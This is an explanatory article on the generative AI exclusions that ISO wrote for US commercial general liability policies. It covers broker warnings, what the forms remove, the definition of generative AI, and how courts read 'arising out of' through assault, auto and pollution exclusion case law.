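# Generative AI exclusions in commercial insurance policies

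## What did brokers warn about, and how does liability cover work?

A generative AI exclusion is a clause in a business insurance policy that removes cover for losses connected with generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, audio, video or computer code. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, wrote ready-made exclusions for the commercial general liability (CGL) policy, the basic policy that protects a business when an outsider claims compensation from it. US insurers have had the option of adding these exclusions to their policies since January 2026.

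On October 21, 2026, the trade publication Insurance Business reported that brokers, who arrange insurance for businesses, were urging clients to check whether their policies still covered AI risks. The article, *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* (Recamara, 2026), linked the warning to ISO's clauses. Its keywords name a brokerage, Bruce Gendelman Insurance, and Big “I”, the trade association of independent insurance agents. In its preface to *Artificial Intelligence Exclusions Are Creeping into Insurance*, by Maschke, Nelson and Simek, Big “I” also tells its member agents and brokers to watch for the exclusions whenever they quote or renew a liability policy.

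Other brokers have sent clients similar warnings. OneDigital's *Your Business Uses AI. Does Your Insurance Know That?* warns that insurers are adding the clause “quietly, at renewal”, and Dimond Bros' *How AI Is Changing Commercial Insurance* urges businesses to review changes in wording before a loss reveals them. Renewal is the time to check because commercial policies usually last twelve months, after which the insurer can change the terms.

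Marsh, one of the largest brokers, criticized insurers. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reported that chief executive John Doyle told investors on October 15 that a broad AI exclusion could create “real confusion and uncertainty”. His colleague Nick Studer argued that some AI risks are familiar perils in which AI is now one of the causes, and that nobody will be able to separate it from the others after a loss. Excluding those risks, he said, produces disputes and gaps in cover. He said other AI risks expose flaws in existing insurance products, which insurers could adapt.

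Brokers have a financial interest in warning clients about gaps in cover. They earn commission on extra cover, and a client who discovers a gap after a loss may sue the broker for not mentioning it. Doyle also acknowledged “very limited claim activity to date”, so the October warnings were about what might happen to future claims, and nobody was reporting a series of unpaid ones.

The clauses were not new in October 2025. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) dates ISO's publication of a set of six forms to July 2025 and the first insurers' filings to a month later. In October, trade analysts at PropertyCasualty360 (2025) gave January 1, 2026 as the proposed effective date. *The New AI Coverage Fight*, a client alert from the law firm Shumaker, cites the main form as CG 40 47 01 26, where the last four digits stand for January 2026. By July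 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described insurers as preparing to exclude AI. The October warning still had practical value, because a twelve-month policy that began in late December 2025 would not reach its first renewal under the new forms until the end of 2026.

A business loses cover only when its insurer attaches an exclusion form to its policy, a point that much reporting blurs. ISO can publish a form that no insurer ever uses. An insurer that wants to use a form in a state normally files it with that state's regulator. Counts of these filings, now in the thousands, therefore measure what insurers have prepared to do, and a business can find out whether it has lost cover only by checking its own policy. Rosanes warns that any policy renewed since August 2025, when insurers made the first filings, may carry an exclusion.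 That warning includes clauses that insurers drafted themselves.

### What a CGL policy pays for

A CGL policy is third-party insurance. The business pays the premium, and if it owes compensation for injuring someone or damaging their property, the insurer pays that person, usually directly, up to the policy's limit. Property insurance covers damage to the business's own building and stock, and workers' compensation insurance covers injuries to its employees.

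Coverage A, one of the two relevant parts of the policy, applies to bodily injury and property damage caused by an accident. Bodily injury includes illness and death. Property damage means physical damage to tangible things or the loss of their use. ISO's standard form does not treat computer data as tangible property, so wiping a customer's files does not count as property damage.

Coverage B applies to “personal and advertising injury”, which covers only a fixed list of wrongs. These include false arrest, wrongful eviction, libel and slander, publishing material that invades someone's privacy, and some kinds of copying in advertisements. The claimant does not have to be physically injured.

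Products and completed operations liability arises away from a business's premises, from goods it has already sold or work it has already finished. Manufacturers need cover for this liability for as long as people use their products, and builders need it long after they leave the site. An ordinary CGL policy includes this cover in Coverage A, with its own limit. Some businesses buy it separately, and ISO wrote a separate AI exclusion for those policies.

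The insurer also has a duty to defend, which means it must provide a lawyer and pay the legal bills when someone sues the business over a matter the policy may cover. These payments usually come on top of the limit for damages. In most states, a court looks mainly at what the claimant alleges, and if any of it could fall within the cover, the insurer must defend the business even against a groundless suit. The duty to pay damages is narrower because it depends on the facts that emerge and on the outcome. An exclusion that clearly applies removes both duties. For a small firm facing a weak lawsuit, losing the legal defence can cost more than losing the cover for damages.

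Many businesses also buy umbrella or excess policies, which pay above the limits of a primary policy such as the CGL. If a business had a primary limit of $1 million and faced a $3 million judgment, these policies would pay the remaining $2 million. Excess policies often adopt the terms of the policy beneath them, so an exclusion in the primary policy can also remove cover under the excess policy.

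### A burst joint

Suppose a plumbing firm installs a water heater in a small office building. Two months later, a joint fails overnight. Water ruins $60,000 of a tenant's stock, and in the morning a delivery driver slips on the wet floor and breaks a wrist. The tenant and the driver sue the firm.

The plumber sends the court papers to its broker, who passes them to the insurer. Because the papers allege property damage and bodily injury from an accident, the insurer appoints a lawyer before anyone has established whether the plumber fitted the joint badly or the landlord tampered with it afterwards. The claims come under completed operations because the plumber had finished the job. If they settle for $110,000, the insurer pays the tenant and the driver. The plumber pays any deductible (the first part of a loss, which the policy doesn't cover) and perhaps a higher premium next year. It also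 pays to redo the joint, because a CGL policy covers the harm that bad work does to other people and their property, but generally not the bad work itself.

Suppose the plumber then writes on its website that the tenant floods offices for the insurance money, and the tenant adds a claim for libel. Coverage B lists libel, so the insurer would normally defend that claim too. The insurer would not have to pay if the plumber knew the accusation was false.

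In another version of the story, the heater never leaks, but the plumber had recommended a model far too large for the building, and the landlord spends an extra $20,000 on gas. The CGL insurer doesn't have to pay damages or provide a lawyer, because nobody is hurt, nothing is broken, and bad advice is not on the Coverage B list.

### Losses that the CGL policy never covered

The landlord's gas bill is an example of a client's purely financial loss from poor advice or faulty professional work. This is the largest class of loss that CGL policies left out long before AI exclusions existed. Consultants, accountants, designers and software firms buy errors and omissions (E&O) policies to cover it. If an accountant relies on a chatbot and files a tax return that costs the client money, a generative AI exclusion in the CGL policy takes away no cover, because the policy would not have paid anyway.

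People also tend to overestimate how much intellectual property cover they have lost. ISO's standard form already excludes most claims over patents, trademarks, trade secrets and copyright, with a narrow exception for a business that infringes someone's copyright, trade dress (the distinctive look of a product or its packaging) or slogan in its own advertisement. A retailer that puts another company's photograph in an advertisement may have cover. A developer that copies books to train a model would usually have none under this policy, because the copying did not take place in an advertisement.

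ISO's standard form already excludes most Coverage B claims against businesses whose trade is advertising, publishing or designing websites for others. *Your Business Insurance May Have Dropped AI Coverage in January 2026*, from the consumer site MoneyGeek, gives the example of a five-person marketing firm that uses an AI tool to write a client's advertisement. A competitor sues over its trademarked slogan, and the insurer refuses to pay because of a generative AI exclusion. The firm could well have lost its claim without that exclusion. A bakery that used the same tool for its own flyer would better illustrate the AI exclusion's effect.

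Businesses fill these gaps with other policies. Taft, another law firm, describes the usual programme in *AI Risks*. It combines the CGL policy with property, cyber, E&O and employment practices cover, plus a directors and officers (D&O) policy for claims against a company's leaders over how they run it. AI can play a part in a claim under any of these policies. In *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI*, the insurer Chubb expects many AI incidents to lead to familiar kinds of claims. It matches bodily injury and defamation to the CGL policy, negligent advice to E&O, discrimination against job applicants to employment practices cover, and privacy breaches mostly to cyber.

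### Who writes the wording

An insurance policy usually has three parts. One page gives the name of the business, the limits and the premium. A long main form sets out what the insurer covers and the standard exclusions, which list the losses it will not pay for. Endorsements are extra pages that change these terms. An endorsement may add cover or remove it, and some that remove cover include a carve-back, which restores part of it. A new exclusion is easy to miss because a single added page can remove cover for a whole class of claim while the main form stays the same for years.

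ISO, which sells no insurance, supplies much of this policy wording. Verisk's *Core Lines 2025 Year In Review Report* describes manuals of rules, loss costs and forms. Loss costs are estimates of what claims will cost, which insurers can use to set prices. Verisk's *Core Lines 2024 Year In Review* puts the library at more than 30,000 forms and endorsements. Shared wording is useful to both sides because a court's reading of a clause in one insurer's policy helps predict how the same clause will work in another's. It also lets a change spread quickly once ISO has drafted it.

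Insurers asked for underwriting tools to deal with the new risk, and Verisk's staff developed the AI exclusions as optional endorsements in response, according to Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Agents also have a channel to ISO through a committee that meets Verisk every year and suggests changes to forms, according to Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*.

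How freely an insurer can change its policy forms depends partly on its legal position. Admitted insurers are licensed in the state where they sell and generally file their forms with its regulator. Surplus lines insurers take risks that admitted insurers turn down, and have much more freedom over wording. If an admitted insurer fails, a state guaranty fund usually pays claims up to a cap, but customers of surplus lines insurers seldom have that protection. Big “I” noted that some surplus lines insurers had introduced AI exclusions before ISO's took effect. More business seems to be moving to the surplus lines market. In *AI should inform underwriting decisions, not make them* (Sellers, 2026), the US head of the specialist insurance firm CFC names AI as one of the causes.

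In a leaflet for brokers, Chubb (2026) predicts that clients will expect them to interpret changing policy wording, point out gaps and anticipate what insurers will argue. Smaller businesses depend more on their brokers. Large construction companies, as Rosanes points out, employ risk managers who can follow new filings, whereas a small contractor relies on its broker to notice them.

### Silent AI

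If the plumber had asked a chatbot which joint to use, the outcome would be the same under a CGL policy with no AI exclusion. The insurer would still ask whether an accident damaged property or injured someone, and how the plumber chose the part would not affect the cover. Coverage lawyers use the term “silent AI” for cover for AI losses that exists only because the policy neither mentions nor excludes AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes how general liability, professional and cyber policies absorbed AI losses this way for years. When a policy expressly covers AI, the cover is called affirmative.

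A policy that doesn't mention AI (silent cover) can still cover AI losses. In *“A-Eye” on Coverage* (2026), the law firm Jones Day, which advises policyholders, finds that many traditional insurance programmes cover a number of AI risks. Fenwick, another law firm, says that a cyber policy, for example, could cover a data breach involving an AI system, and a technology errors and omissions (E&O) policy could cover liability for faulty software.

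The weakness of silent cover is that nobody agreed on it in advance. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) covered a think-tank report warning that silent wording could lead to disputes over cyber, E&O and third-party claims. Insurers complain instead that they may be carrying a risk they never charged for, and they struggle to measure it. *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns* (Rosanes, 2026) reports the insurer's view that confirmed AI claims understate its true exposure, because further losses sit unlabelled inside cyber, D&O and liability policies. For example, if the plumber's insurer had paid for the flood, its records would probably show water damage and not mention AI. This complicates Doyle's remark about limited claims.

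Insurers faced a similar problem with computer attacks, known as "silent cyber", when ordinary policies paid for hacking losses that their drafters had never considered. Karg (2026), in *In a Shifting Digital-Risk Landscape, Is Your GL Policy Leaving You Exposed?*, traces how general liability insurers withdrew that cover in steps from 2014. At first they excluded most data breaches but often kept cover for bodily injury, so a worker injured by a hacked machine could still bring a covered claim. A later ISO endorsement, dated December 2023, excludes injury and damage resulting from a "cyber incident", whatever form the harm takes, and most insurers have adopted it or something like it. This changed the test from the kind of information lost to the cause of the loss, and ISO's generative AI exclusions also depend on cause.

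## What do the standard exclusions say?

ISO wrote three generative AI exclusions for general liability insurance. The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury and property damage “arising out of” generative AI under Coverage A, and personal and advertising injury arising out of it under Coverage B. It also defines generative AI.

The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), numbered CG 40 48, contains only the Coverage B sentence and the definition. A business with this form in its policy is still covered for bodily injury and property damage, even if a chatbot caused them. The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), numbered CG 35 08, has the same main title but applies to the separate policy that some businesses buy for products and completed operations. That policy covers only bodily injury and property damage, so the form has nothing to remove under Coverage B.

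| Form | Policy it changes | AI losses it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | CGL | Bodily injury, property damage, personal and advertising injury | Claims that do not arise out of generative AI |
| CG 40 48 | CGL | Personal and advertising injury | Bodily injury and property damage, even from generative AI |
| CG 35 08 | Separate products and completed operations policy | Bodily injury and property damage | Claims that do not arise out of generative AI; any CGL policy the business also holds |

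In an ordinary CGL policy, CG 40 47 is the form that removes the cover a contractor relies on after a job closes. Rosanes describes CG 35 08 as the form that does this, but that is true only for a contractor who buys the cover separately. A contractor with an ordinary policy who looked only for CG 35 08 could miss the exclusion.

CG 40 47 and CG 40 48 can be added to both versions of the CGL policy, as Big “I” notes. The more common “occurrence” version covers bodily injury or property damage that happens while the policy is in force, even if the lawsuit comes years later. A new exclusion therefore doesn't affect an injury that happened under last year's policy. Coverage under the “claims-made” version depends on when the claim is made, so a new exclusion can remove cover for an earlier accident.

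### The definition of generative AI

All three forms use the same definition of generative AI. Verisk told regulators that it was “generally based on” existing definitions from government sources and the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state insurance regulators coordinate. Gale (2025), in *AI definitions a challenge for liability insurers' exclusions*, looked for a close match elsewhere and found none. A 2023 White House order described generative AI as producing “derived synthetic content”. The NAIC's model bulletin of the same year described content that resembles existing material without directly copying it. ISO's definition does not require the content to be synthetic or new, and it adds the word “responses”.

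The definition begins with a "machine-based learning system or model", which leaves out software that only follows rules a programmer wrote, such as a spreadsheet formula or a telephone menu. The words "or model" extend the definition beyond finished products to, for example, a model that an employee downloads and runs on an office computer. Many AI products stop learning before they go on sale, and a policyholder might argue that these are not "learning systems". The argument is weak, because the next phrase describes training that has already taken place.

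The phrase "trained on data" barely narrows the definition. It sets no minimum amount of data and doesn't specify who must do the training. Almost everything that engineers call machine learning meets it, including systems built decades before ChatGPT.

Only the last part of the definition, “the ability to create content or responses”, therefore separates generative AI from other AI. A large language model that a firm uses only to sort invoices still meets the definition because it is able to write text. ISO's definition also doesn't require a user prompt, so it would include a program that drafts replies to emails unasked. Policyholder Pulse quotes a definition from the insurer Hamilton that does refer to output in response to user prompts.

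ISO's form lists text, images, audio, video and code as examples of content or responses, but says the list is not complete, so a three-dimensional design for a machine part could also count. According to National Law Review, a policy that names particular AI applications will miss others and fall behind the technology. The open list addresses that problem, but it leaves the outer limit vague, and ISO doesn't define “content” or “responses”. Big “I” points out that courts normally give an undefined word its dictionary or everyday meaning. The everyday meaning of “response” is broad enough to include both an essay and a beep.

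### Five tools

A chatbot built on a large language model plainly meets the definition, since it learned from data and composes text. An image generator does too. A chatbot that follows a fixed script does not, because it didn't learn from data. Some customer service systems are harder to classify. They use a trained model to work out what the customer wants, then display an answer that employees wrote. Such a system gives responses, but employees created them, and ISO's wording doesn't make clear which fact matters.

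Translation software probably meets the definition of generative AI, because current tools learn from large collections of text and produce new sentences. Businesses that have used it for years may not think of it that way. Suppose a manufacturer translates a chainsaw manual with one of these tools, the software drops the word "not" from a warning in the Spanish version, and a user is hurt. The manufacturer could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply because a translation only reproduces someone else's content, but that would be hard to argue about a sentence the software got wrong.

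A spam filter is a harder case. It is a trained system, but it only sorts messages. If a landlord's filter hides a tenant's email about a loose railing and a visitor later falls, the insurer would have to argue that the label "spam" is a response that the filter created. That reading would make nearly every machine-learning system generative, so the word "generative" would add nothing. It also fits poorly with the definition's five examples, which are all things that a person might otherwise write, draw, record or program. The definition is better read as not covering the filter, though an insurer could cite the word "responses" to argue that it does.

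A machine-vision system that rejects cracked bottles on a production line falls outside the exclusion, as a spam filter does, if it only passes or fails each bottle. A newer system could fall within it if the model can also describe the crack in words. The exclusion requires only that the model be able to produce such text, so an insurer could rely on it when a cracked bottle cuts a customer, even if the factory had never switched the descriptions on.

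*New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*, by the law firm Cohen Seglias, takes a broader view, warning construction companies that CG 40 47 may be broad enough to bar claims involving any aspect of AI. The warning is fair because an insurer might argue this, but that reading is hard to reconcile with a definition that depends on creating something. Verisk also describes a narrower purpose for the exclusion. When Gale asked why the exclusions covered only generative AI, Joseph Lam, the Verisk vice president responsible for general liability, said that businesses had used AI for decades and that insurers had reported unique risks from generative tools. Gale adds that such exclusions would not necessarily apply to biased software for hiring or lending. However, a court would start with the words of the policy and might give little weight to what a drafter told a journalist.

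### What the forms leave out

None of the three forms is limited to the policyholder's own use of AI. The standard CGL exclusion for cars, by contrast, applies to vehicles that someone insured under the policy owns, operates, rents or borrows. Under CG 40 47, a hardware shop could lose cover because a supplier used a chatbot to write the assembly instructions for a ladder, even if nobody at the shop used AI or knew the supplier had. The exclusion refers to injury arising out of the system or model itself and doesn't mention "use", so the parties must work out what kind of connection is enough to trigger it.

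The forms also don't set a minimum amount of AI use for the exclusion to apply. Matt Levin, head of research at the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage, told Rosanes that it could apply even if a contractor used AI for only one estimate or design decision, provided that piece of work contributed to a later claim. Using a chatbot to estimate the cost of roof tiles should not, by itself, remove cover when a worker drops a hammer on a passer-by, because the estimate did not contribute to the injury.

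This is a practical concern in construction because contractors now use these tools in routine work. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* lists estimating, scheduling, safety, design coordination and project communications among the tasks for which contractors may be using them. Cohen Seglias gives examples of errors that could lead to physical harm, including a flawed AI-generated structural calculation and an invented building specification.

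CG 40 47 also has no carve-back. Insurers often kept cover for bodily injury when they first excluded data breaches, but ISO did not do so in this form, nor did it keep cover for work that a qualified person had checked. If an engineer reviews an AI-generated calculation and misses the mistake, the review may help the business argue that human error caused the accident, but no exception in the form restores the cover.

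The same 2025 filing includes an assault and battery exclusion, CG 40 51, which PropertyCasualty360 prints alongside the AI forms. It applies to an actual, alleged or threatened assault by anyone. It separately excludes an insured's failure to prevent the assault and negligence in hiring, training or supervising the attacker. ISO could have put a similar list in the AI forms but did not. A policyholder could therefore argue that a claim for poor supervision of employees who used a chatbot remains covered. The insurer would reply that "arising out of" is already broad enough to include it.

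### Optional forms, and why an insurer might choose the narrow one

All three forms are optional, so an insurer can add one to some customers' policies and not to others. When ISO supplied final copies on August 7, 2025, it cautioned that it was not announcing the forms' implementation in any jurisdiction, according to PropertyCasualty360's (2025) summary of the notice.

Insurers may present the exclusion as a clarification. PropertyCasualty360's analysts partly support that view. They say ISO's general liability policies were not written with generative AI in mind and that the endorsements make this clear. But they also conclude that adding any of the forms will generally reduce cover, because the policies did not specifically exclude AI before. This conclusion is more useful to a business whose policy has no AI exclusion, because it supports a claim for silent cover.

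An insurer worried mainly about what AI tools write or draw has a reason to choose CG 40 48, because most of the claims it fears would come under Coverage B. These claims are also closer to the lawsuits people have brought. Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that most AI litigation so far had concerned intellectual property, privacy, discrimination, consumer protection and securities. Physical harm is less common in these cases, but Big “I” mentions a lawsuit in which the parents of a child who died by suicide alleged that a chatbot had contributed to the death.

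CG 40 48 is also easier to sell. A restaurant or roofing company buys a CGL policy largely in case somebody gets hurt, and may look for another insurer if the policy excludes injuries whenever AI played a part. McMullin expects this kind of market pressure to make some insurers hesitate over broad exclusions. Gallagher warns that the gap CG 40 47 creates can also affect contractors' compliance with contracts and their ability to bid for work. With CG 40 48, contractors would keep the bodily injury and property damage cover that project owners are likely to care about most.

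CG 40 48 is less attractive to an insurer covering a business that uses AI to design machinery or write safety instructions. An expensive claim against such a business would probably be for physical injury, which the insurer would still have to pay.

### Are there six forms or three?

Rosanes counts six ISO forms but names only these three. The others are probably versions for umbrella and excess policies, but their form numbers are unconfirmed. Verisk's *2025 Year in Review* reports that endorsements on generative AI and other new risks were filed in several lines of business that year, and it lists an umbrella endorsement update beside the general liability one. ISO has coordinated umbrella and general liability changes before. In 2019 it introduced umbrella and excess exclusions for risks such as e-cigarettes and genetically modified organisms, and many of that year's changes matched new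 CGL endorsements (PropertyCasualty360, 2019).

The figure could also be a miscount. PropertyCasualty360's first analysis of the general liability filing covers exactly six new exclusions: three on AI, two on assault and battery, and one on human trafficking.

Verisk was still planning ISO's AI exclusions for businessowners policies, which combine property and liability cover for small firms. It planned to introduce these and versions for farms in 2026, and expected to file the businessowners forms in the second half of the year. A small firm with a businessowners policy may therefore be affected even if its policy doesn't include CG 40 47, because the equivalent form would have a different number and the insurer may have written its own.

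### A defamatory flyer

Suppose a bakery asks a chatbot to write a flyer comparing it with a rival. The chatbot's draft includes a made-up claim that health inspectors closed the rival twice because of rats. The owner believes the claim and prints 2,000 copies of the flyer. The rival sues for libel, and the case costs $40,000 to defend and $90,000 to settle.

Without an AI endorsement, the insurer would normally defend the claim under Coverage B and pay the settlement, less any deductible. As in the plumber's case, this applies only if the owner believed the story.

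Under CG 40 47, the bakery would probably have to pay the whole $130,000, because the chatbot meets the definition and the false story came directly from it. The insurer might still have to begin the defence if the rival's court papers describe the flyer without mentioning AI. The result is the same under CG 40 48, because its Coverage B exclusion is identical.

CG 35 08 does not affect the libel claim, because it changes only a separate products and completed operations policy, which would not cover libel even without the endorsement. If the bakery also has a CGL policy without an AI exclusion, that policy applies as before.

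The results change if the chatbot instead writes a cake label that leaves out almonds, and a customer with an allergy is hospitalized. This is bodily injury from a product. An ordinary CGL policy would cover it if the policy had no endorsement or had CG 40 48, but CG 40 47 would probably remove the cover. If the bakery had bought its products cover separately, CG 35 08 would probably remove the cover under that policy.

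Both examples are easy in one respect, because the chatbot made the mistake that caused the harm. If the owner had invented the story about the rats and asked the chatbot only to correct the spelling, the chatbot would still be generative AI under ISO's definition, but it would be much less clear whether the libel arose out of generative AI.

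## How far does "arising out of generative AI" reach?

Even if a chatbot only corrected the spelling on the bakery's flyer, the insurer could refuse to pay the rival's libel claim because the claim has some connection with generative AI. Whether the insurer may do so depends on the meaning of "arising out of", which the ISO forms don't define. Insurers take it to mean any causal link between the AI and the injury. Policyholders argue that the AI must be the real source of the injury, not just a tool that someone used.

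American courts have interpreted "arising out of" in exclusions for cars, assaults and pollution for more than fifty years. Those cases are the best available guide to the AI forms, but they do not all agree, because state law governs insurance contracts and each state's highest court has the final say on how to read them.

### Any causal link will do

Insurers' best authority is the New York Court of Appeals' *Mount Vernon Fire Insurance v. Creative Housing Ltd* (1996). A woman who was assaulted in an apartment building sued the owner for failing to keep the premises safe. The owner's liability policy excluded any claim "based on" assault and battery. The court held that "based on" and "arising out of" mean the same thing in an exclusion and that neither phrase is ambiguous. It then applied a but-for test, under which the exclusion applies if the victim would have no claim without the assault.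 The exclusion therefore applied even if the owner's own carelessness made it liable to the victim, and even though the attacker was a stranger to the owner.

An insurer can use this reasoning against a business that failed to check a chatbot's work. The business would say the claim is about its own poor supervision, but the landlord made much the same argument and lost.

In Texas, insurers can quote *Utica Nat. Ins. Co. of Texas v. American Indem. Co.* (2004), a state Supreme Court case that the policyholder's side partly won. A technician at a surgical center stole an anesthetic by drawing it out of glass ampoules with a dirty syringe and refilling them with saline. Patients who later received injections from those ampoules caught hepatitis C, and four of them sued the anesthesiologists' association. The association's general liability policy excluded injury "due to" professional services.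 The insurer argued that it owed nothing, even if the doctors had given the injections with perfect care, because the injections were a professional service and nobody would have caught the virus without them.

The court rejected that argument because "due to" requires a fairly direct link. It contrasted the phrase with "arising out of", which appeared in other exclusions in the same policy and which it said requires only but-for causation. The cause does not have to be direct or "proximate", meaning close enough to the harm for the law to hold someone responsible. ISO used "arising out of" in its AI forms, so a Texas insurer starts with the broader of the two phrases. A policyholder can reply that the court took its definition of "arising out of" from an earlier case about a clause that granted cover, where a broad meaning helps the customer.

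Even lawyers who act for policyholders accept that the phrase is broad. Crawford (2026) warns in *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* that a claim only tangentially connected to generative AI could fall within the ISO forms. Shumaker expects parties to argue about how close the connection must be, since the insurer probably does not have to show that AI was the only cause.

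A pure but-for test has no obvious stopping point, though. If scheduling software moves a concrete delivery from Monday to Tuesday, and on Tuesday the truck hits a cyclist, the cyclist would have been safe but for the software. A court would be very unlikely to deny cover on that ground. Courts applying the New York test can avoid that result because they look at the legal claim. In an earlier case that *Mount Vernon* relied on, the court applied an assault exclusion because the victim could not establish negligence without proving the assault. The cyclist, by contrast, can prove careless driving without mentioning the schedule.

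### The policyholder's best case involves a pistol

Policyholders rely on the Supreme Court of California's *State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co. v. Partridge* (1973). Partridge had filed down the trigger mechanism of his pistol to give it a hair trigger. While hunting from his car, he drove off the road and hit a bump, and the gun went off and paralyzed his passenger. His car insurance had a limit of $15,000. His homeowner's policy offered another $25,000 in coverage but excluded injuries "arising out of the use" of a motor vehicle.

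In Partridge's case, the court said that courts read grants of cover broadly and exclusions narrowly, so "arising out of" can have a narrower meaning in an exclusion than in a grant of cover. But it based its decision on a different rule, that a liability insurer must pay when a covered risk and an excluded risk are both proximate causes of an accident. Partridge was negligent in filing the trigger, and that made him liable wherever the gun went off. If it had gone off while he was walking through the woods, the homeowner's policy would plainly have covered him.

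This rule applies to CGL policies. The Supreme Court of California later stopped lower courts from using it for first-party property insurance, where the policyholder claims for its own losses, but left it in place for liability cover. The court also applied the rule to a pollution dispute in which the State of California sought cover for two accidental overflows, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *New California Supreme Court Decision Reaffirms Concurrent Proximate Cause Rule*. The insurers said the State could not show which part of the damage the overflows had caused, but the court refused to give them judgment on that basis.

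The covered cause has to be independent of the excluded one, and many policyholders fail to show this. Haight Brown & Bonesteel, a law firm, describes a later case in which a driver struck and killed a young child. The parents argued that the driver's wife had negligently failed to watch the child, and that the couple's homeowner's policy should cover her negligence despite its car exclusion. The California appeal court sided with the insurer because her failure to supervise the child did harm only through the moving car, whereas Partridge's gun could have hurt someone with no car nearby. California appeal courts have also read "arising out of" broadly in some other exclusions, so policyholders can rely on *Partridge* less than its language suggests.

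Texas deals with multiple causes differently. A guide from the American College of Coverage Counsel, ACCC (2023), sets out the combinations that the *Utica* court distinguished. The insurer pays if the covered cause produced the loss by itself, or if each cause was enough to produce it alone. It does not pay if the excluded cause produced the loss by itself, or if the loss needed both. Texas courts call that last combination "concurrent causation", and it defeats the claim, whereas California courts use "concurrent" for causes that lead to coverage. Partridge's gun fired only because of both the filed trigger and the bump, so he could well have lost in Texas.

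*AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, a post on the law firm Pillsbury's blog for policyholders, Policyholder Pulse, adds that courts have often refused to let an exclusion "swallow" the cover that the customer bought. If nearly every part of a business eventually involves some AI tool, an exclusion for anything connected with AI could leave the policy covering almost nothing. This argument has some force for a company whose main product is AI-generated content. It helps a roofer much less, because the policy would still cover claims unrelated to generative AI, such as those for falls from ladders.

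### Who has to prove what

The policyholder must first show that the claim falls within the policy's basic coverage, such as accidental injury to an outsider. The insurer must then prove that an exclusion applies. A Texas statute puts that burden on the insurer, as the Supreme Court of Texas noted in the hepatitis case. In *Aydin Corp. v. First State Ins. Co.* (1998), the Supreme Court of California held that the policyholder must then prove any exception to the exclusion.

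That last rule will matter to businesses that negotiate changes to the AI forms. If an insurer agrees to restore cover for work that a qualified person has checked, the business would have to prove that the check took place. A brief, informal check, such as an engineer looking over a calculation and approving it in a chat message, may leave little evidence.

Courts also resolve ambiguity against the insurer. In Texas, a court must adopt the policyholder's reading of an exclusion if it is reasonable, even when the insurer's reading seems better. Under California law, an exclusion must be "conspicuous, plain and clear". Jones Day expects some insurers to deny claims because of incidental AI use and advises policyholders to cite these rules in response.

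How much the rules help depends on which words are in dispute. New York's highest court has called "arising out of" unambiguous and said that a phrase isn't ambiguous just because the two sides read it differently. A New York policyholder would do better to challenge the definition of generative AI, because the word "responses" in it is vague and no court has interpreted it. That argument could win the whole claim in the case of the landlord's spam filter.

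Even on assault exclusions, not every state follows New York. McGivney and Kluger's *NJ Court Declines to Enforce Policy Exclusion for Assault and Battery* describes a case in which someone sexually assaulted a tenant whose landlord had allegedly ignored a window that would not lock. The exclusion again used the words "based on Assault and Battery", but the New Jersey court declined to enforce it.

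### Suits that mix AI with other allegations

If even one claim in a suit might be covered, the insurer must generally defend the whole suit, including the parts about AI. Phelps Dunbar's *Insurer's Duties to Defend and Indemnify* (2025) explains that in Texas, whether the insurer must also pay damages depends on the facts that a judgment or settlement establishes.

The hepatitis case shows that an insurer may have to help defend a suit before it is clear whether it must contribute to the settlement. The patients alleged that the doctors gave them contaminated medicine and that the association failed to lock up its drugs. Careless storage was not treated as a professional service in that case, so the insurer had to help pay for the defence. The suit had settled for about $1 million, but the Texas court would not yet order the insurer to contribute to it. The court sent the case back for a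 factfinder to decide whether the doctors had also been careless in treating the patients. If they had, the two kinds of carelessness had combined and the exclusion applied.

Claimants' lawyers usually list every theory they can think of, but in New York this does not always oblige the insurer to provide a defence. In a 2020 case, a bar manager assaulted a customer, who sued on several grounds, including the unsafe condition of the premises. The bar argued that this ground had nothing to do with assault. The appeal court held that the insurer owed no defence, because without the assault the customer would have had no claim on any ground.

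A suit that describes one AI mistake as negligent design, negligent training and failure to warn may still be a single excluded claim. If a suit alleges that either a bad AI calculation or poor welding brought down a staircase, the insurer would normally have to defend it, because the welding might turn out to be the only cause. The insurer would probably do so under a "reservation of rights", a letter in which it states that it may still refuse to pay damages once the facts are known.

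Many complaints will not mention AI. Someone hurt by a collapsing staircase, for example, does not know who or what sized the steel. Texas courts let an insurer use evidence from outside the complaint to dispute its duty to defend only within narrow limits, and not when that evidence overlaps with whether the policyholder is liable. How a business arrived at a faulty design is closely tied to its liability, so a Texas insurer that suspects a chatbot was involved may have to pay for the defence anyway.

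### What happened to the pollution exclusion

Policyholders' lawyers often compare the AI exclusions with the "absolute" pollution exclusion, which ISO introduced in the mid-1980s after insurers faced enormous claims for cleaning up contaminated land. It defined a pollutant as almost any irritant or contaminant, so read literally, the exclusion could bar a claim by a shopper who slipped on spilled drain cleaner. Insurers applied it to claims well beyond toxic waste, and several courts refused to allow this.

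In American States v. Koloms (1997), a furnace in a commercial building leaked carbon monoxide and made people inside ill. The Supreme Court of Illinois accepted that the gas could fit the literal definition of a pollutant but looked at why insurers had written the exclusion. It limited the clause to traditional environmental pollution and held that the insurer had to defend the building's owners.

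The Supreme Court of California reached a similar result in *MacKinnon v. Truck Insurance Exchange* (2003). A landlord faced a claim that pesticide used on the property had harmed a tenant, and the landlord's policy excluded injuries from the "discharge, dispersal, release or escape of pollutants". The court held that this wording did not plainly exclude ordinary negligence with a toxic chemical, and that the exclusion applied only to what people commonly think of as pollution.

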